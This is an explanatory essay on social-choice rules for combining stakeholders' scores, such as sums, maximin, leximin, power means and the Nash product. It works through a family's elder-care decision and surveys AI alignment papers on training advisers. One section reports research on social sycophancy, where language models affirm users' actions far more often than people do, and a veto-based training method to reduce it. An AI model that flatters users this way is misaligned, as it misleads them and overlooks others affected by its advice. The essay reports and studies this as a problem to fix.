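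The father's attitude to gambles put the paid carer six-sevenths of the way up from the residential home to living with his daughter. But perhaps the carer would raise his well-being only halfway, and the score is higher because he hates to gamble. John Weymark added that the choice of these numbers is itself arbitrary. Replacing every utility with its square root would preserve the ranking of sure outcomes, but the overall value would no longer be a weighted sum of the new numbers.

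Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that the theorem alone doesn't prove utilitarianism. If everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being, adding utilities ranks two people at 5 above one at 10 and one at 0, since 4.47 is more than 3.16, even though total well-being is the same. That is prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Given impartiality, the theorem does establish a link between risk and inequality. If individuals should be neutral about risks to their own well-being, society should be neutral about how well-being is spread, and if they should be cautious, society should give priority to the worse off.

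Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether Sen had an independent measure of well-being in mind. People can usually say which of two outcomes is better for someone, but she argues that before decision theory, the meaning of "well-being" didn't settle how to compare the sizes of differences in it. Harsanyi supplied one way to do so. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", though she accepts the separate criticism that Harsanyi reached only weighted utilitarianism.

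Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen more directly. They start with a utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total welfare, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The welfare numbers then have to be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities after all, and anyone who meets the conditions must use a weighted sum of them. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the ranking can be extended. If the father really is cautious about his own welfare, no such extension exists, and a critic who thinks caution is reasonable can reject the assumption.

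An adviser that asks for ratings from 0 to 10 departs even further from the theorem's assumptions. People rating a residential home don't normally think about gambles, so Harsanyi's argument doesn't directly support adding up their ratings. The adviser could ask each person one or two questions about gambles to check whether the gaps between their ratings roughly match the gaps implied by their answers.

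### A fair chance

Another objection concerns the second premise. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) considered a government allocating a single indivisible good between two people with equal claims to it. The government can give the good to the first person or toss a coin. With equal weights, both policies have the same expected total, yet many people think the coin toss is better because it gives the second person a chance.

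The independence axiom is responsible. It says that mixing each of two lotteries with the same chance of a third doesn't change which of the two is better. If it makes no difference who gets a good, independence implies that tossing a coin for it is neither better nor worse than giving it to one person outright. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak requirements of fair chances conflict with this axiom.

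Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall a case from 1841 in which a seaman called Holmes helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge said that the crew should have drawn lots. He thought this would be fair and would also guard against partiality, which is also a concern when an opaque system chooses between people.

Harsanyi disagreed, arguing that life already distributes talents and luck at random. He asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Critics of randomisation also point out that anyone who thinks tossing a coin is fairest beforehand seems to have the same reason to toss again after every result. Epstein and Segal reply that once the coin has been tossed, the loser has had a chance and no longer has an equal claim. Their alternative rule therefore lowers the weight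 of people who had better prospects under the result that didn't occur.

Another option is to keep adding the scores but change the scores themselves. *Fairness and risk attitudes* discusses the proposal to treat losing a fair draw and being passed over as different outcomes. If the loser's score is 2 after a coin toss but 0 without one, and the winner's is 10 in both cases, the total is 12 with the toss and 10 without it. The paper cautions that it is hard to say exactly how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether this can always be done without contradiction. An adviser using this approach may need people to score the procedure as well as the result.

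### What a total leaves out

A total doesn't show how the scores are spread. Maxsum ranks option A, with scores of 8, 8 and 2, level with an option that everyone scores at 6. Sen pointed this out in 1973, and Epstein and Segal's rule addresses it. In its symmetrical form, the rule squares the average score and subtracts a multiple of the variance, a measure of spread. But it penalises inequality only moderately. Even at the highest penalty allowed for three people, A beats the paid carer by 32.0 to 31.7.

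Small gains can also add up to outweigh a large loss. Moving from the paid carer to the residential home raises the user's score by five points, lowers the father's by six and lowers the brother's by one. The total falls by two points, so maxsum ranks the carer higher. If three cousins each prefer the home by one point, perhaps because it is nearer, the total instead rises by one point and maxsum ranks the home higher, though the father's loss is as large as before. In the kindergarten example from *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, if an extra toy is worth a thousandth of a life to each child, it would take toys for 1,001 children, rather than four, to outweigh one child's death.

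Utilitarians reply that the scores should already reflect diminishing benefit. A fifth evening of caring in one week is harder on an exhausted daughter than a first would be on her brother, so properly measured scores already favour sharing the evenings. The CEV post argues that equality is valuable because people are averse to risk, and that their utilities already reflect this aversion. Adding a separate term for equality would then count it twice.

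This is a good answer when the thing being shared is money or evenings, but it is less convincing for the scores themselves. Even when the scores already account for every diminishing benefit, 8, 8 and 2 has the same total as 6, 6 and 6, and the prioritarian still thinks 6, 6 and 6 is better.

Commenters on the post raise the "utility monster", a being that gets far more utility from resources than anyone else and so has a claim on nearly everything. The author replies that one can give the monster a small weight. That would work, but Harsanyi's theorem doesn't justify choosing that weight, so the reply relies on a separate judgment about fairness.

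### Compromises that no weights select

Unequal weights can't always rescue a compromise. Suppose two stakeholders score three options as follows: X (10, 0), Y (0, 10) and Z (4, 4). None is Pareto-dominated. If the first stakeholder has weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, X totals $10w$, Y totals $10(1-w)$ and Z always totals 4. But

$$\max\{10w,\;10(1-w)\}\ \ge\ 5\ >\ 4$$

so either X or Y beats Z whatever the weights. Maximin picks Z easily, because its lowest score is 4 and theirs is 0.

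A graph with one person's score on each axis shows why. Points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. Maximising the total means sliding this line outwards until it reaches the last option. Z lies below the line from X to Y, which passes through (5, 5). Whatever the weights, the sliding line therefore passes Z before it reaches at least one of X and Y.

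If an adviser gives the user and the father equal weights, no weight for the brother makes the family's paid carer (B) win either, though B comes close. On a plot of the user and father's average score against the brother's score, A is at (8, 2), D is at (3.5, 9) and B is at (6, 5). The line from A to D passes through (6, 5.11), slightly above B, so A or D always has a higher weighted score. If the brother scored the carer at 5.2 instead of 5, B would win for some weights.

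If the options form a continuous range whose outer edge curves outwards, every undominated point maximises some weighted sum, although an extreme point may need a zero weight. A straight edge is the borderline case. No weights would make an option at (5, 5) the sole winner, because it would tie with X and Y at equal weights and lose at any others. One commenter on the CEV post worries about this case, because fairness may single out a point in the middle of a straight edge, while a weighted sum is either equal along the whole edge or highest at one end. Vamplew and colleagues observe that linear weights may fail to capture the behaviour designers intend, so many multi-objective systems use non-linear functions instead.

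Harsanyi's defenders argue that if the scores are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, a coin toss between X and Y is worth 5 to each person, so both prefer it to the certain 4 from Z. A family might accept that reasoning when deciding who gets the spare room at Christmas. It is harder to accept when the toss could leave someone with an irreversible result that they score at 0, or when the scores are only ratings and nobody knows whether either person would take the gamble.

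## Choosing by the lowest score

In the care example, maximin picks B, the paid carer, because nobody scores it below 5. Choosing B over A gains the brother three points, but the user loses three and the father loses one. The total falls by only one point, but maximin would pick B even if the loss were much larger. If the user and the father both scored A at 10, its total would be 22 against 17 for B, and maximin would still pick B. Only each option's lowest score affects the result, so the father could lower his score for B from 7 to 5 without changing the choice.

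### Ties and leximin

Suppose the adviser finds another care agency, to which the user, the father and the brother give scores of (5, 6, 5). B, whose scores are (5, 7, 5), Pareto-dominates it, because the father prefers B and the others are indifferent. But both options have a lowest score of 5, so maximin ranks them equally and may select the worse one.

*Leximin* fixes this by sorting each option's scores from lowest to highest, regardless of who gave them, and comparing the lists position by position until they differ. B's sorted scores are (5, 5, 7) and the other agency's are (5, 5, 6), so B wins because its third score is higher. If one option Pareto-dominates another, its sorted scores are at least as high in every position and higher in at least one, so leximin never picks a dominated option.

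Like maximin, leximin gives priority to the lowest scores. It ranks (5, 6, 6) above (5, 5, 10), although the second has the larger total. The underlying idea is the economist Peter Hammond's equity axiom. Under this axiom, if two options differ for only two people, and one person is worse off than the other under both options, the option that is better for the worse-off person ranks higher.

The repair works only when the lowest scores are exactly equal. Ties are common when people give whole numbers from 0 to 10. If a model estimates scores to two decimal places, the lowest scores will usually differ, if only by 0.01, and leximin will choose an option without comparing the second-lowest scores.

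### Vetoes and thresholds

A veto is maximin on a two-point scale. Let each stakeholder give an option 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The lowest score is then 1 when everyone accepts the option and 0 when anyone objects. A minimum threshold $t$ turns ordinary scores into vetoes:

$$v_i(a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_i(a)\ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

| Threshold for the family | Options that nobody vetoes |
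|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B, D |
| 3 | B, D |
| 4 or 5 | B |
| 6 or more | none |

Maximin picks the last option to survive as the threshold rises. A fixed threshold requires less information, since people need only agree on what one line means, such as "I could not live with this". But it may leave no options, or leave several, in which case the adviser needs a second rule. It also gives a good deal of power to anyone who vetoes options they could in fact live with.

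### Rawls's case for the worst off

The usual moral defence of maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their place in it. He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. They would then adopt the difference principle, which allows economic and social inequalities only if these bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

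Harsanyi, by contrast, assumed in his argument for average utility that people had an equal chance of occupying every place in society. Rawls thought that they would have no basis for such probabilities, that they would care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and that other principles might leave them with a life they couldn't accept. He considered it rational under those three conditions to choose the option with the best worst outcome.

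The difference principle is very different from a rule for score tables. It applies to a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and economic system, and measures advantage by primary goods, which include rights, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. People want these goods whatever their other aims, so Rawls could avoid comparing how satisfied they are. He also compared the lifetime prospects of social groups rather than individuals' reactions to a single decision.

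In the family's case, the brother has the lowest score under A. He may also be the healthiest and richest of the three, and then Rawls's principle gives him no special protection. Rawls wrote in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) that maximin wasn't meant for small-scale situations, such as a doctor deciding how to treat patients. An adviser that uses maximin for a family needs a different argument, perhaps that relatives who must live with a decision shouldn't impose a very bad result on one of them.

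### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi's main objection to Rawls in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) was that maximin gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, even when that person would gain almost nothing and everyone else would lose a great deal. For example, if the scores for A in the family's table were changed to (10, 10, 4.9), maximin would still select B, with (5, 7, 5). The brother would gain a tenth of a point, while the user would lose five points and the father three.

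In one of Harsanyi's examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy. The second has terminal cancer and would live only a few more months with the drug. Maximin favours the second patient, who is worse off, but Harsanyi thought the drug should go to the first. He also criticized the reasoning about risk behind maximin, because someone who always avoided the worst possible outcome would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a bad one in New York, since the flight to Chicago might crash.

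Rawls's restriction of the difference principle to basic institutions is one answer to the medical example. Harsanyi responded that scale is irrelevant to the example, since a whole society can also face a shortage of a life-saving drug. Rawls also argued in *A Theory of Justice* that the principle isn't intended for such abstract possibilities, because in a just society the prospects of different groups tend to rise together. That may be true of economic systems, but the scores in a family's table aren't linked in this way, so any combination can occur.

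A more technical reply is that the objection relies on comparing the sizes of gains and losses, while maximin requires comparing only levels. If people can compare only levels, nobody can call the brother's gain trivial next to the user's loss. This reply works for someone who doubts that the sizes of gains and losses can be compared. An adviser who believes that the brother's gain of a tenth of a point is smaller than the user's loss of five points cannot use it, and Harsanyi's objection then seems decisive against applying maximin without exceptions.

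### One stakeholder can settle the choice

Adding a stakeholder can lower an option's lowest score or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. Suppose the adviser also asks the brother's wife, who disapproves of paid care on principle. She scores B at 1 and the other three options at 6. B's lowest score falls from 5 to 1, so maximin now picks D, in which the father moves in with her and the brother. Her low score is enough to reject B, even though the other three people all found the carer tolerable. Maxsum picks A whether or not her scores are included.

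An option is more likely to be vetoed as the group grows. If each person independently has a 90% chance of accepting an option, the chance that everyone accepts it is 73% for three people, 35% for ten and 4% for thirty. Maximin is also unaffected by how many people give the same scores, so ten relatives who score every option identically have no more influence than one.

Someone who gives every option a low score can determine the choice alone. If the father's scores were a tenth as large (0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4), his would be the lowest for every option, and maximin would pick his favourite, A. That may be right if he is really so unhappy. But he may just score harshly, or a model may have estimated his scores badly, and maximin doesn't average out errors in the lowest score.

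### Training a chatbot with vetoes

Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, use vetoes to train language models that give personal advice. Their target is social sycophancy, the tendency of models to affirm users' actions much more often than people do. They suggest that it arises partly because models concentrate on the user and overlook others whom the advice affects. Their method, Pluralistic Preference Optimization (PlurPO), uses the model's own guesses about those people:

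1. A frozen copy of the model reads the user's account of a conflict, lists people whose interests are involved and keeps the three most relevant. When a researcher asks whether to let AI write conference reviews, it keeps the papers' authors, the official overseeing the reviews and the researcher's partner.
2. The model in training writes ten replies. Some answer the user directly, some take a stakeholder's perspective, and some respond to the story as another person might tell it. The variety is necessary because most direct replies side with the user.
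3. The frozen copy classifies each reply as endorsing the user or pushing back. It then simulates the three stakeholders and the user, who each accept or veto that stance.
4. Training makes the model more likely to produce replies that all four accept than replies that at least one vetoes. The standard version repeats the whole cycle three times.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PlurPO on four small models, with 1,000 training and 1,000 test prompts from each of four datasets. Two datasets come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. In one, the verdict in the top-rated reply counts as correct. In the other, each conflict appears twice, once from each side, so a model contradicts itself if it clears both narrators.

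| Dataset | What the figure measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| General advice questions | gap from the human endorsement rate, in percentage points | 17.8 | 8.0 |
| Statements of intent to cause harm | endorsement of the user | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Forum posts, user judged to be in the wrong | endorsement of the user | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Forum conflicts told from both sides | both narrators cleared | 62.9% | 26.6% |

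These large improvements didn't come from evasive answers. Qwen3-8B, the model the researchers studied most closely, took an explicit position in 15.7% of its responses to statements of harmful intent before training and 85.5% afterwards. It did become too critical in one respect, as it more often blamed forum users whom readers had cleared.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat the stakeholders as a constraint, instead of aggregating their preferences, to avoid a "tyranny of the majority". With a majority vote, three simulated people could approve a reply that the fourth finds unacceptable. The argument is reasonable, but the experiments don't test it, because no version of PlurPO replaces the veto with a majority vote or a count of acceptances.

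The comparisons do show that simulating stakeholders matters. Without training, Qwen3-8B endorsed 52.3% of the harmful statements on which it took an explicit position. Telling it to consider the people affected reduced this to 12.7%, and full PlurPO reduced it to 2.8%. When the model chose the replies it preferred during training, without simulating stakeholders, the figure rose to 59.2%. The benefit could therefore come from considering other people at all, and a majority rule might have worked as well.

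The match with human advice also depends on tuning. On the general questions, people endorsed the user about half the time. Qwen3-8B's rate was 83% after one cycle of training, 70% after two and 45% after three. The researchers used separate questions to choose settings that would bring the rate close to the human one, and they suspect that further training would push it too low. They also had no real stakeholders to confirm that the simulated vetoes were realistic.

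Unanimity was hard to reach even with four judges. In a sample from the first cycle, at least one judge vetoed about 84% of the replies that challenged the user and 85% of those that endorsed the user. When the researchers applied the same settings to Llama 3.1 8B, the simulated stakeholders vetoed every reply, so there was nothing to learn from. A coding agent then had to adjust the procedure for that model. One permitted change was to drop the user's veto if it blocked nearly all criticism.

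### Writing a statement for the least satisfied person

If every available option is bad for someone, it may be better to write a new one than to choose among them. Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, do this for groups that want a joint statement. They represent each participant by a language model prompted with that person's opinion. A participant's score for a statement is the logarithm of the probability that this model would write it.

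In Blair and Larson's illustration, one person wants solar power and another wants nuclear. "Go nuclear" has probabilities of 0.20 and 0.60 for them respectively, and a proposal for clean energy that prioritises solar has 0.49 and 0.14. Clean energy "with a diverse portfolio" has the highest minimum, with 0.56 and 0.63. In practice, there are too many possible statements to list, so Blair and Larson use beam search, which builds several statements a word or part of a word at a time and keeps the partial versions with the highest minimums.

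They measured the results by perplexity for the least satisfied participant. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. Across three political questions, it averaged 2.87 for beam search, 6.35 for picking the best of four ordinary drafts, and 9.67 for a version of the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements and revises them after criticism and voting.

An appendix to an earlier version, Blair and Larson (2025), reports less favourable results for beam search with a different model. Beam search scored 7.84 and the best of 50 ordinary drafts scored 7.43, where lower is better. When GPT-4.1 ranked the statements on each participant's behalf, the best of 50 also ranked higher for the least satisfied person. Maximin may be a good target even if searching at every word is needlessly elaborate.

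The bigger problem is that the scores may not measure satisfaction. Asked in one question whether we live in a golden age of democracy, two of five participants said yes, two said no and one thought most Western countries were doing comparatively well. The beam-search statement began "We are not living in a golden age of democracy", which contradicts at least two of them, yet its perplexity was far better than that of the more balanced drafts. In a separate test using 42 people's opinions on abortion, Blair and Larson found that model probabilities predicted people's ratings only weakly. They recommend using the statements as material for discussion, not as binding decisions.

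### Minimums over groups

Averaging scores within groups before taking the minimum stops a single person from deciding the choice alone. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to training a language model. The method sorts people into groups with similar preferences, learns a reward model for each group, and then repeatedly adjusts the language model to improve the average reward of whichever group has the lowest.

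In tests with annotators simulated by GPT-4, they compared MaxMin-RLHF with ordinary training on data in which one group outnumbered the other ten to one. Judged by the smaller group's preferences, the ordinarily trained model beat the untrained one in about 45% of comparisons, averaged over three datasets. MaxMin-RLHF raised this to 57% without any loss for the larger group. Ordinary training on equal numbers from each group reached 53%, so a simpler method achieved much of the gain.

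Maximin also needs reward levels that can be compared across groups, which the reward models' training data doesn't provide. The models learn from comparisons between pairs of responses, which depend only on differences in reward. Adding five to every reward for one group would fit that group's choices equally well, but could change which group has the lowest average.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked people directly about their approval of answers to contested political questions. They propose that a neutral answer is one that opposing sides approve of equally, at the highest level possible. They treat each side's average approval as one score, discard every answer that another answer Pareto-dominates, and pick the remaining answer with the smallest gap between the sides' scores.

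Choosing the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approvals is the same as maximin when the undominated answers form a continuous range that includes some favouring each side. Moving along the range raises one side's approval and lowers the other's, so the lower approval is highest where the two are equal. With a short list of answers, the rules can differ. If two answers have approvals of (0.70, 0.62) and (0.61, 0.63), the second has the smaller gap, but maximin picks the first because its lower approval is 0.62 rather than 0.61.

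Stray and colleagues recruited 7,434 people in the United States to rate answers on 20 issues, including abortion and gun control. The answers were five models' default answers, two one-sided answers and a "balanced" answer with a short paragraph for each side. On every issue, at least one answer had an average approval above 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1, from both sides. The balanced answer came closest to their standard on 60% of the issues.

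| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Lower | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | **0.68** | **1.37** |
| Claude's default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.34 |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 1.32 |
| One-sided, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.22 |
| One-sided, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 1.22 |

On these averages, maxsum also picks the balanced answer. The study is good evidence that people who disagree can approve of the same answer, but it gives little reason to prefer maximin to maxsum. An adviser using either rule would usually do well to present both sides.

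Group averages also hide strong disapproval by individuals. About 4% of the ratings of balanced answers were very low, and one participant objected to the answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Using the lowest score among all 7,434 people would have been useless, but using the lower of two sides' average scores makes the result depend on who defines the sides. Stray and colleagues suggest identifying the sides from the distribution of opinion, so that any sufficiently large group with similar views is represented. They acknowledge that equal approval gives each person on a smaller side more influence, and regard this as a protection for minorities.

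## The highest single score and the rules in between

The maximum-score rule, the reverse of maximin, compares options by their highest score. In the care example it picks C, the residential home, because the user scores it at 10, the highest score in the table. The father scores C at 1, but the rule would pick it even if he scored it at 0. B, the paid carer, comes last because nobody scores it above 7.

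The rule can also rank an option higher after points are taken from the person who has least. Suppose a change to option A, in which the father moves in with his daughter, takes two points from the brother and gives them to the father. The scores go from (8, 8, 2) to (8, 10, 0). The total stays at 18 and the lowest score falls to 0, but the highest rises from 8 to 10, so A now ties with C for first place. This violates the Pigou–Dalton principle, which Endriss sets out formally and which holds that a transfer that narrows the gap between two people and leaves the total unchanged never makes an outcome worse. Maxsum satisfies the principle only weakly, since it ranks the outcomes before and after such a transfer equally.

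In large groups the rule hardly separates the options. If each person independently has a 10% chance of giving an option full marks, the chance that somebody does is 27% for three people, 65% for ten and 96% for thirty, so most options tie at 10 in the larger groups.

### When one enthusiast is enough

The maximum-score rule makes sense when someone who loves an option can take it up alone. Suppose the adviser suggests ways for relatives to keep the father company, and the user loves the idea of reading to him. Her brother's low score for reading aloud doesn't matter, because he doesn't have to do it. The choice of a home is different because the father has to live there.

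The same division applies to group recommendation. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (2025) calls this rule Most Pleasure. It could suit friends who will each watch at home and can skip what they dislike, but it is a poor way to choose the one film they will all sit through.

The rule also suits a group that wants one excellent idea and can tolerate many failures. *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 55 of the largest venture capital firms investing in the United States, and 35 answered. For the earliest ("seed") investments, 60% let a single partner go ahead whatever the others thought, and another 30% did so unless someone vetoed the deal. At the next stage, the share letting one partner decide fell to 20%, and more firms required a majority or a consensus. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, letting any one partner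 approve a deal means following the highest vote, just as letting any one partner veto it means following the lowest.

Malenko, Nanda and colleagues report in *Catching outliers*, the version that the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2024, that the firms say they do this to avoid missing exceptional companies. In their model, each partner sees a different aspect of a start-up, such as the team, the product or the market, and the company's value is the sum of these aspects. This approach works when the aspects have heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are fairly common, because an outstanding company then probably has one extraordinary strength and several mediocre features, and most partners will be unimpressed by it. If extreme values are rare, an outstanding company is more likely to be very good in many respects, and a majority vote will find it.

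In a numerical example, a fund with five partners makes 25 investments. The chance that at least one returns ten times the money or more is 55.7% if a single partner can champion an investment and approve it alone, 20.2% with majority voting and 15% with unanimity. The advantage of champions disappears if partners back projects for private reasons, because no other partner has to agree before the fund's money is spent.

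These partners share the returns, so a high score is evidence about something they all want, but the user's 10 for the residential home is evidence only about what suits her. The fund also can't lose more than it invests in a bad company, and it has 24 other chances, whereas the father would have one home.

### One formula from the minimum to the maximum

Maximin, maxsum and the maximum-score rule all belong to one family, the power means. For positive scores from $n$ people, the power mean with exponent $p$ is

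$$M_p(a)=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(a)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$ this is the ordinary average, which ranks options as maxsum does. As $p$ rises, the highest score has more influence. At $p=20$, for example, a score of 10 adds about 90 million times as much to the sum as a score of 4. As $p\to+\infty$, only the highest score counts. With negative exponents the smallest score produces the largest term, and as $p\to-\infty$ only the lowest score counts. The formula is undefined at $p=0$, but as $p$ approaches 0 from either side, the result approaches the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the scores.

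| Exponent | A: with the user | B: paid carer | C: residential home | D: with the brother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (minimum) | 2.00 | **5.00** | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| −1 | 4.00 | **5.53** | 2.22 | 4.32 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 5.04 | **5.59** | 3.42 | 4.76 |
| 1 (average) | **6.00** | 5.67 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| 2 | **6.63** | 5.74 | 6.24 | 5.94 |
| 4 | 7.23 | 5.91 | **7.65** | 6.92 |
| +∞ (maximum) | 8.00 | 7.00 | **10.00** | 9.00 |

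B wins for exponents below about 0.6, A from there to about 2.8, and C above that. D never wins at any exponent, although it does win under a weighted sum if the brother's weight is high enough. The power mean treats all three people alike, and its exponent changes only how much high scores count relative to low ones.

A small gain for someone at score $s$ counts in proportion to $s^{p-1}$. Under option A, the brother is at 2 and his sister at 8. With $p = 0$, a small gain for him counts four times as much as the same gain for her, and with $p = -1$, sixteen times as much. With $p = 2$, her gain counts four times as much as his. Values of $p$ below 1 therefore express prioritarianism, and values above 1 give more weight to people who have more. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) accepts the rules with $p$ below 1 as measures of welfare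 because maximising them rewards more equal distributions. It also accepts the minimum and the sum as limiting cases.

A power mean with an exponent below 1 can also select a compromise that no weighted sum would. In the earlier example, X scores (10, 0), Y scores (0, 10) and Z scores (4, 4), so either X or Y beats Z whatever the weights. The power mean selects Z at every exponent below about 0.76.

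Most power means require a stronger assumption about the scores, that everyone shares both a unit and a zero. If the family had scored the options from 10 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, with the same gaps between scores, the geometric mean would pick A instead of B, because 18 × 18 × 12 is 3,888 and 15 × 17 × 15 is 3,825. Maxsum, maximin and the maximum-score rule would all make the same choices as before. An exponent of exactly 0.4, for example, is hard to defend when nobody can explain what a score of zero means.

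### Weights that attach to ranks

An ordered weighted average gives its weights to positions in the order of scores, whoever occupies them. For each option, sort the scores from lowest, $s_{(1)}$, to highest, $s_{(n)}$, and compute

$$\mathrm{OWA}(a)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}w_k\,s_{(k)}(a)$$

*An Efficient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Fair Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2018) lists the familiar rules that this formula includes. Equal weights give the sum, weight on only the first position gives the minimum, and weight on only the last gives the maximum. Leximin is the limit as the differences between the weights grow without bound. Putting all the weight in the middle gives the median, which picks A for the family, with a median score of 8.

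Using a single position has a theoretical justification when only the levels of people's scores can be compared. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) reports that, under a few standard conditions, a rule must then judge every option by the person at one fixed rank, who could be the worst off, the median or the best off. If we also require, for equity, that moving benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their order never makes an outcome worse, only the worst-off rank remains and the maximum-score rule is excluded.

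If people's differences are comparable as well, a rule can spread the weight over several positions. When the weights are positive and strictly decrease from the lowest score up, the ordered weighted average is a generalised Gini index. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the calculation for the two leading options is:

$$\text{B: } \tfrac12\cdot5+\tfrac13\cdot5+\tfrac16\cdot7\approx5.33 \qquad \text{A: } \tfrac12\cdot2+\tfrac13\cdot8+\tfrac16\cdot8=5.0$$

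D gets 4.33 and C gets 3.5. The same results come from adding an option's lowest score, the sum of its two lowest and the sum of all three, then dividing by six. These three figures are 5, 10 and 17 for B, and 2, 10 and 18 for A. The options tie on the sum of the two lowest, so B wins because its three-point lead on the lowest score outweighs A's one-point lead on the total. For other weights, B beats A whenever $w_1>w_2+w_3/3$.

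The classic Gini weights for three people are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Weighting the scores this way gives the average score multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. B wins again, by 5.22 to 4.67.

These rules give the largest weight to the brother under A, the father under C and the user under D, so nobody has to decide in advance which relative is the vulnerable one. Vamplew and colleagues describe learning systems that apply decreasing weights of this kind to stakeholders. One extended version also lets designers give priority to chosen stakeholders.

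However, ranks are a crude guide to need. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the lowest-scoring of three people gets three times the weight of the highest-scoring, whether their scores are 5.0 and 5.2 or 0 and 10. John Weymark's 1981 theorem, which *Axiomatic structure of k-additive capacities* (2007) restates, derives ordered weighted averages from a condition that makes this explicit. If two options put people in the same order, giving each person the same extra points in both, in amounts that also follow that order, must not change which option is better. A prioritarian could reject that condition, because the extra points may lift the worst-off person out of hardship and make the remaining gaps less important.

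### Multiplying the scores

The Nash product multiplies the scores and picks the option with the largest result:

$$\arg\max_a\prod_i s_i(a)$$

B wins with a product of 175, ahead of A with 128, D with 108 and C with 40. The geometric mean gives the same ranking, since taking a root doesn't change the order. The comparison between two options depends only on the ratio of each person's scores for them. Moving from A to B multiplies the user's score by 5/8, the father's by 7/8 and the brother's by 5/2, so the product is multiplied by about 1.37. A change of unit doesn't affect these ratios, which is the advantage that Vamplew and colleagues report for the product in systems that serve several people.

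John Nash proposed the product in 1950 as a solution to a bargaining problem. Two people can gain by agreeing, and each has a known fallback if they don't. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains over the fallback. For a group, with $d_i$ as stakeholder $i$'s score for the fallback, it maximises

$$\prod_i\bigl(s_i(a)-d_i\bigr)$$

over the options that leave nobody worse off than the fallback. Subtracting $d_i$ gives zero a clear meaning, but it also brings bargaining power into the result. Suppose that without an agreement the father carries on alone, which the user and father score at 0 and the brother at 5. A and C would leave the brother worse off than that, and B would gain him nothing. Only D, in which the father moves in with him, benefits all three, with gains of 3, 4 and 4 and a product of 48. The brother gets his favourite option because he can tolerate having no plan.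 This may be a good prediction of how the family would bargain, but it is a weak reason for an adviser to recommend D.

Multiplying scores also causes problems when some are zero or negative. An option with scores of (10, 10, 0) has a product of 0 and loses to one with (1, 1, 1), so a single zero acts as a veto even if the person who gave it only meant "my least favourite". Two negative scores multiply to a positive number, so (−2, −3, 5) gets 30 and beats (3, 3, 3), which gets 27. Adding a constant to make every score positive avoids both problems, but the choice of constant can change the winner.

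Some designers want the veto. *GTAlign* (2025) trains language-model assistants to maximise $\sqrt{UL}$, where $U$ is the user's welfare and $L$ is a measure of the model's, and requires the result to be zero whenever either is zero. Power means with negative exponents also meet this requirement, while those with positive exponents don't, so it is a reason to reject the sum more than a reason to choose the product.

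Chen and Hooker, in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, treat Nash's solution and "proportional fairness" as the same thing. An option is proportionally fair if, for a move to any other option, the percentage changes in the stakeholders' scores add up to zero or less. The two ideas agree when the possible scores form a continuous range that bulges outwards, but they can differ when there are only a few options. Moving from A to B changes the family's scores by −37.5%, −12.5% and +150%, a total of +100%. Moving back changes them by +60%, +14% and −60%, a total of +14%. The family therefore has no proportionally fair option, though it does have one with the largest product.

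### A total with a floor

A threshold for vetoes can leave several options standing, and maxsum can then choose among them:

$$\arg\max_a\sum_i s_i(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_i s_i(a)\ge t$$

The family gets A if the floor is 2 or less. Raising the floor to 3 removes A and C, and B then beats D by 17 to 16. B also wins with a floor of 4 or 5. No option passes a floor of 6, so the adviser needs a fallback, such as maximin or a search for new options.

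The floor answers most of Harsanyi's objection to maximin. When A's scores were (10, 10, 4.9) and B's were (5, 7, 5), maximin still chose B because the brother scored it a tenth of a point higher. Both options pass a floor of 3, and A then wins on total score, 24.9 to 17. But a floor of 5 rejects A over the same tenth of a point, so the rule works best when the floor marks a real change in someone's life, such as the father no longer being able to wash himself safely.

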